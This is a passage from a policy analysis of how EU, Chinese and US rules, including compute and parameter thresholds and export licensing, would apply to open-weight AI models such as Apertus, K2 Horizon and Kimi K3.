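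| Same size, more text | 70 billion | 23.8 trillion |
| Both increased in proportion | 88 billion | 18.9 trillion |

A mixture-of-experts model could have far more parameters in total.

There is less room for further updates to the existing model, because later training by the same developer counts toward the total under the guidelines. Version 1.5 brought that total to about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves room for roughly 6.8 trillion more training tokens at this model size. The developers' own estimate of their compute is 7 percent higher than the formula's, which would leave about 5.3 trillion. Version 1.5 used 2 trillion, so the Swiss team could make two or three more updates of that length before reaching the threshold.

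The team would then need an EU representative and a much wider set of safety tests. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, identifies four specific dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The Swiss weapons tests did not cover biological or nuclear weapons. Other duties are poorly suited to a published model. The Act requires developers to track serious incidents, which is difficult when people run the model offline. They must also protect the model from theft, which is pointless once anyone can download it.

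Teams that adapt Apertus are unlikely to take on these duties. Under the guidelines, a team that modifies someone else's model counts as its new developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Apertus 1.0 70B, that means training on about 5 trillion more tokens. A project like SEA-LION v3, which used 200 billion tokens, would reach only 4 percent of that threshold.

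### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Exporters would need a licence for the weights, source code and other core technology of the most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk, a model would count as one of these if it met any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. The ranking could be for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not name a ranking body.

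According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ministries would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, if it meets set thresholds, and of models trained on China's "core data". They would require only a licence for AI that helps find software vulnerabilities.

The draft is more lenient on open release than those thresholds suggest. It doesn't cover technology that is already public, so nobody would have to stop using Kimi K3. Future open releases would qualify for automatic licences. The ministry told reporters that such exports can basically go ahead as soon as the exporter files (reprinted in IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute was less sure what this would mean in practice (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could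 affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). Even an automatic licence would give officials a record of each release and a procedure they could later tighten.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the list as a proposal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). One part is already binding, and since 16 October exporters have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including when they license model weights for use abroad. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release.

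Chinese state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax confirmed its registration covered some recent and forthcoming models. The state media account did not name the model versions or the countries they could be exported to, according to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026). The account therefore shows that the procedure works for some releases, but not how it would apply to a model above the thresholds.

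The regulated companies also helped shape the rules. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reports that state media quoted two lawyers who said officials had changed some of the AI entries since an early draft and had taken up several of the companies' concerns. Officials need engineers' advice to write a workable threshold, but the companies have an interest in where it is set.

Ding and Anderson report that recent releases from the Chinese developers Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive hacking abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before publishing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights.

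The draft is a plausible reason for these changes, but probably not the only one. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared, and had already carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. American companies had also begun to restrict their most capable hacking models. Nobody has published test scores showing how much ability the Chinese developers removed, or whether fine-tuning can restore it. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive material out of training is cost-effective but imperfect.

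### American law and published weights

American export rules have long excluded software and technology that anyone can obtain freely. The first US controls on model weights, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, followed that principle. They required licences to export the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, but excluded published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this exclusion left most open development outside the rule. According to ChinaTalk, the government rescinded the rule in May 2025, though Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration was not enforcing the controls.

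The June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on other powers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies them as the Commerce Department's power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and its power to tell a particular company that it needs a licence because exports might reach foreign military intelligence. Treating access to a model as an export was new. Reddie argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that the government's authority remains unsettled, because export rules deal with things that cross a border, while Anthropic's weights stayed in the United States.

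If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter from the department would have changed very little. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

The clearest point for a government to intervene is before release. Requiring a licence could delay an American developer's first upload, but it might conflict with constitutional protections for speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system regardless. Just Security objects on practical grounds that developers who needed licences would have to check who their users were, which would end open access, and that the controls would do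 little about misuse inside the United States.

The US government cannot order ETH Zurich to withdraw Apertus. It has leverage over foreign institutes mainly through American processors and download sites. If it tried to make Hugging Face remove LLM-jp-4 or K2 Horizon, it would first have to get around the exclusion for published material, and the institutes could still offer the files from their own servers.

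Tech Policy Press proposes that the US government include open-weight models in its risk reviews without banning them. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights.

### What each threshold would catch

China's rules would not apply to foreign institutes, and the EU's apply only to models offered in the EU. The table therefore compares the thresholds as if every country had adopted them, giving each model's size as a percentage of each threshold.

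| Model | EU: 10²⁵ FLOP | China: 10²⁶ FLOP | China: 2 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 71% | 7% | 4% |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 27% | 3% | 19% |
| A.X K1 | 20% | 2% | 26% |
| LLM-jp-4 8.6B | 6% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Prelude 9B | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

None of these models reaches a numerical threshold, and ranking them by compute is misleading. Apertus comes closest to the EU's threshold, but K2 Horizon is much more capable with less compute because it is a newer mixture-of-experts model that gained more capability from each operation.

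One practical advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, so regulators can ask for tests while there is still time to change the model. But a compute threshold needs regular revision, and China's may already be too high to cover Chinese developers' models. ChinaTalk reports that the most compute-intensive Chinese models have used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of China's. One of Alibaba's largest models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. It would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach China's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten times as many as Apertus 1.0 was trained on.

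The parameter threshold covers that model, Kimi K3 and two others, and it will cover more if developers keep building larger models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But a developer can stay below the threshold by choosing a design with 1.9 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk notes that the draft gives companies an incentive to publish larger models before the rule becomes final.

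China's two numerical thresholds would also have missed the models that cause most concern about hacking, including the DeepSeek models used in the VAPOR PANDA attacks and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. No model from DeepSeek or Z.ai exceeds 2 trillion parameters, and by 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP. Much smaller models can be dangerous too. The Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters scored higher on command-line work than the largest K2 Horizon model, and the image generators that people misuse to make child sexual abuse material are far below all of these thresholds.

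The top-ten test is the only one of China's three that could apply to DeepSeek or GLM-5.3. It might also apply to K2 Horizon, which did well on long tasks with software tools. But a ranking compares a model with its competitors, and a model that drops to eleventh place because others have improved can do just as much harm as before. Taken literally, the draft would also require a licence for one of the world's ten safest models, since safety is among the criteria. Another entry restricts translation technology for Chinese and minority languages above a set standard. A similar Swiss rule might cover Apertus because of its Romansh, even though it has more dangerous abilities.

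A better capability threshold would name a harmful task and a level of success, such as breaking into a standard test network without human help. It would give developers a reason to weaken the dangerous ability, as Tencent and Moonshot appear to have done, whereas a parameter limit only rewards them for making the model smaller. But the results would arrive only after the institute has paid for training, and they would depend on how hard the testers try. For open weights, testers would also have to tamper with copies of the model and test those.

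The EU's approach comes closest to combining the two. Developers must test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the Commission can add a smaller model on other evidence. It is hard to predict whether the Commission would add K2 Horizon, because there is not yet a test of how much the model helps with weapons or attacks on networks, which would be the most relevant evidence.
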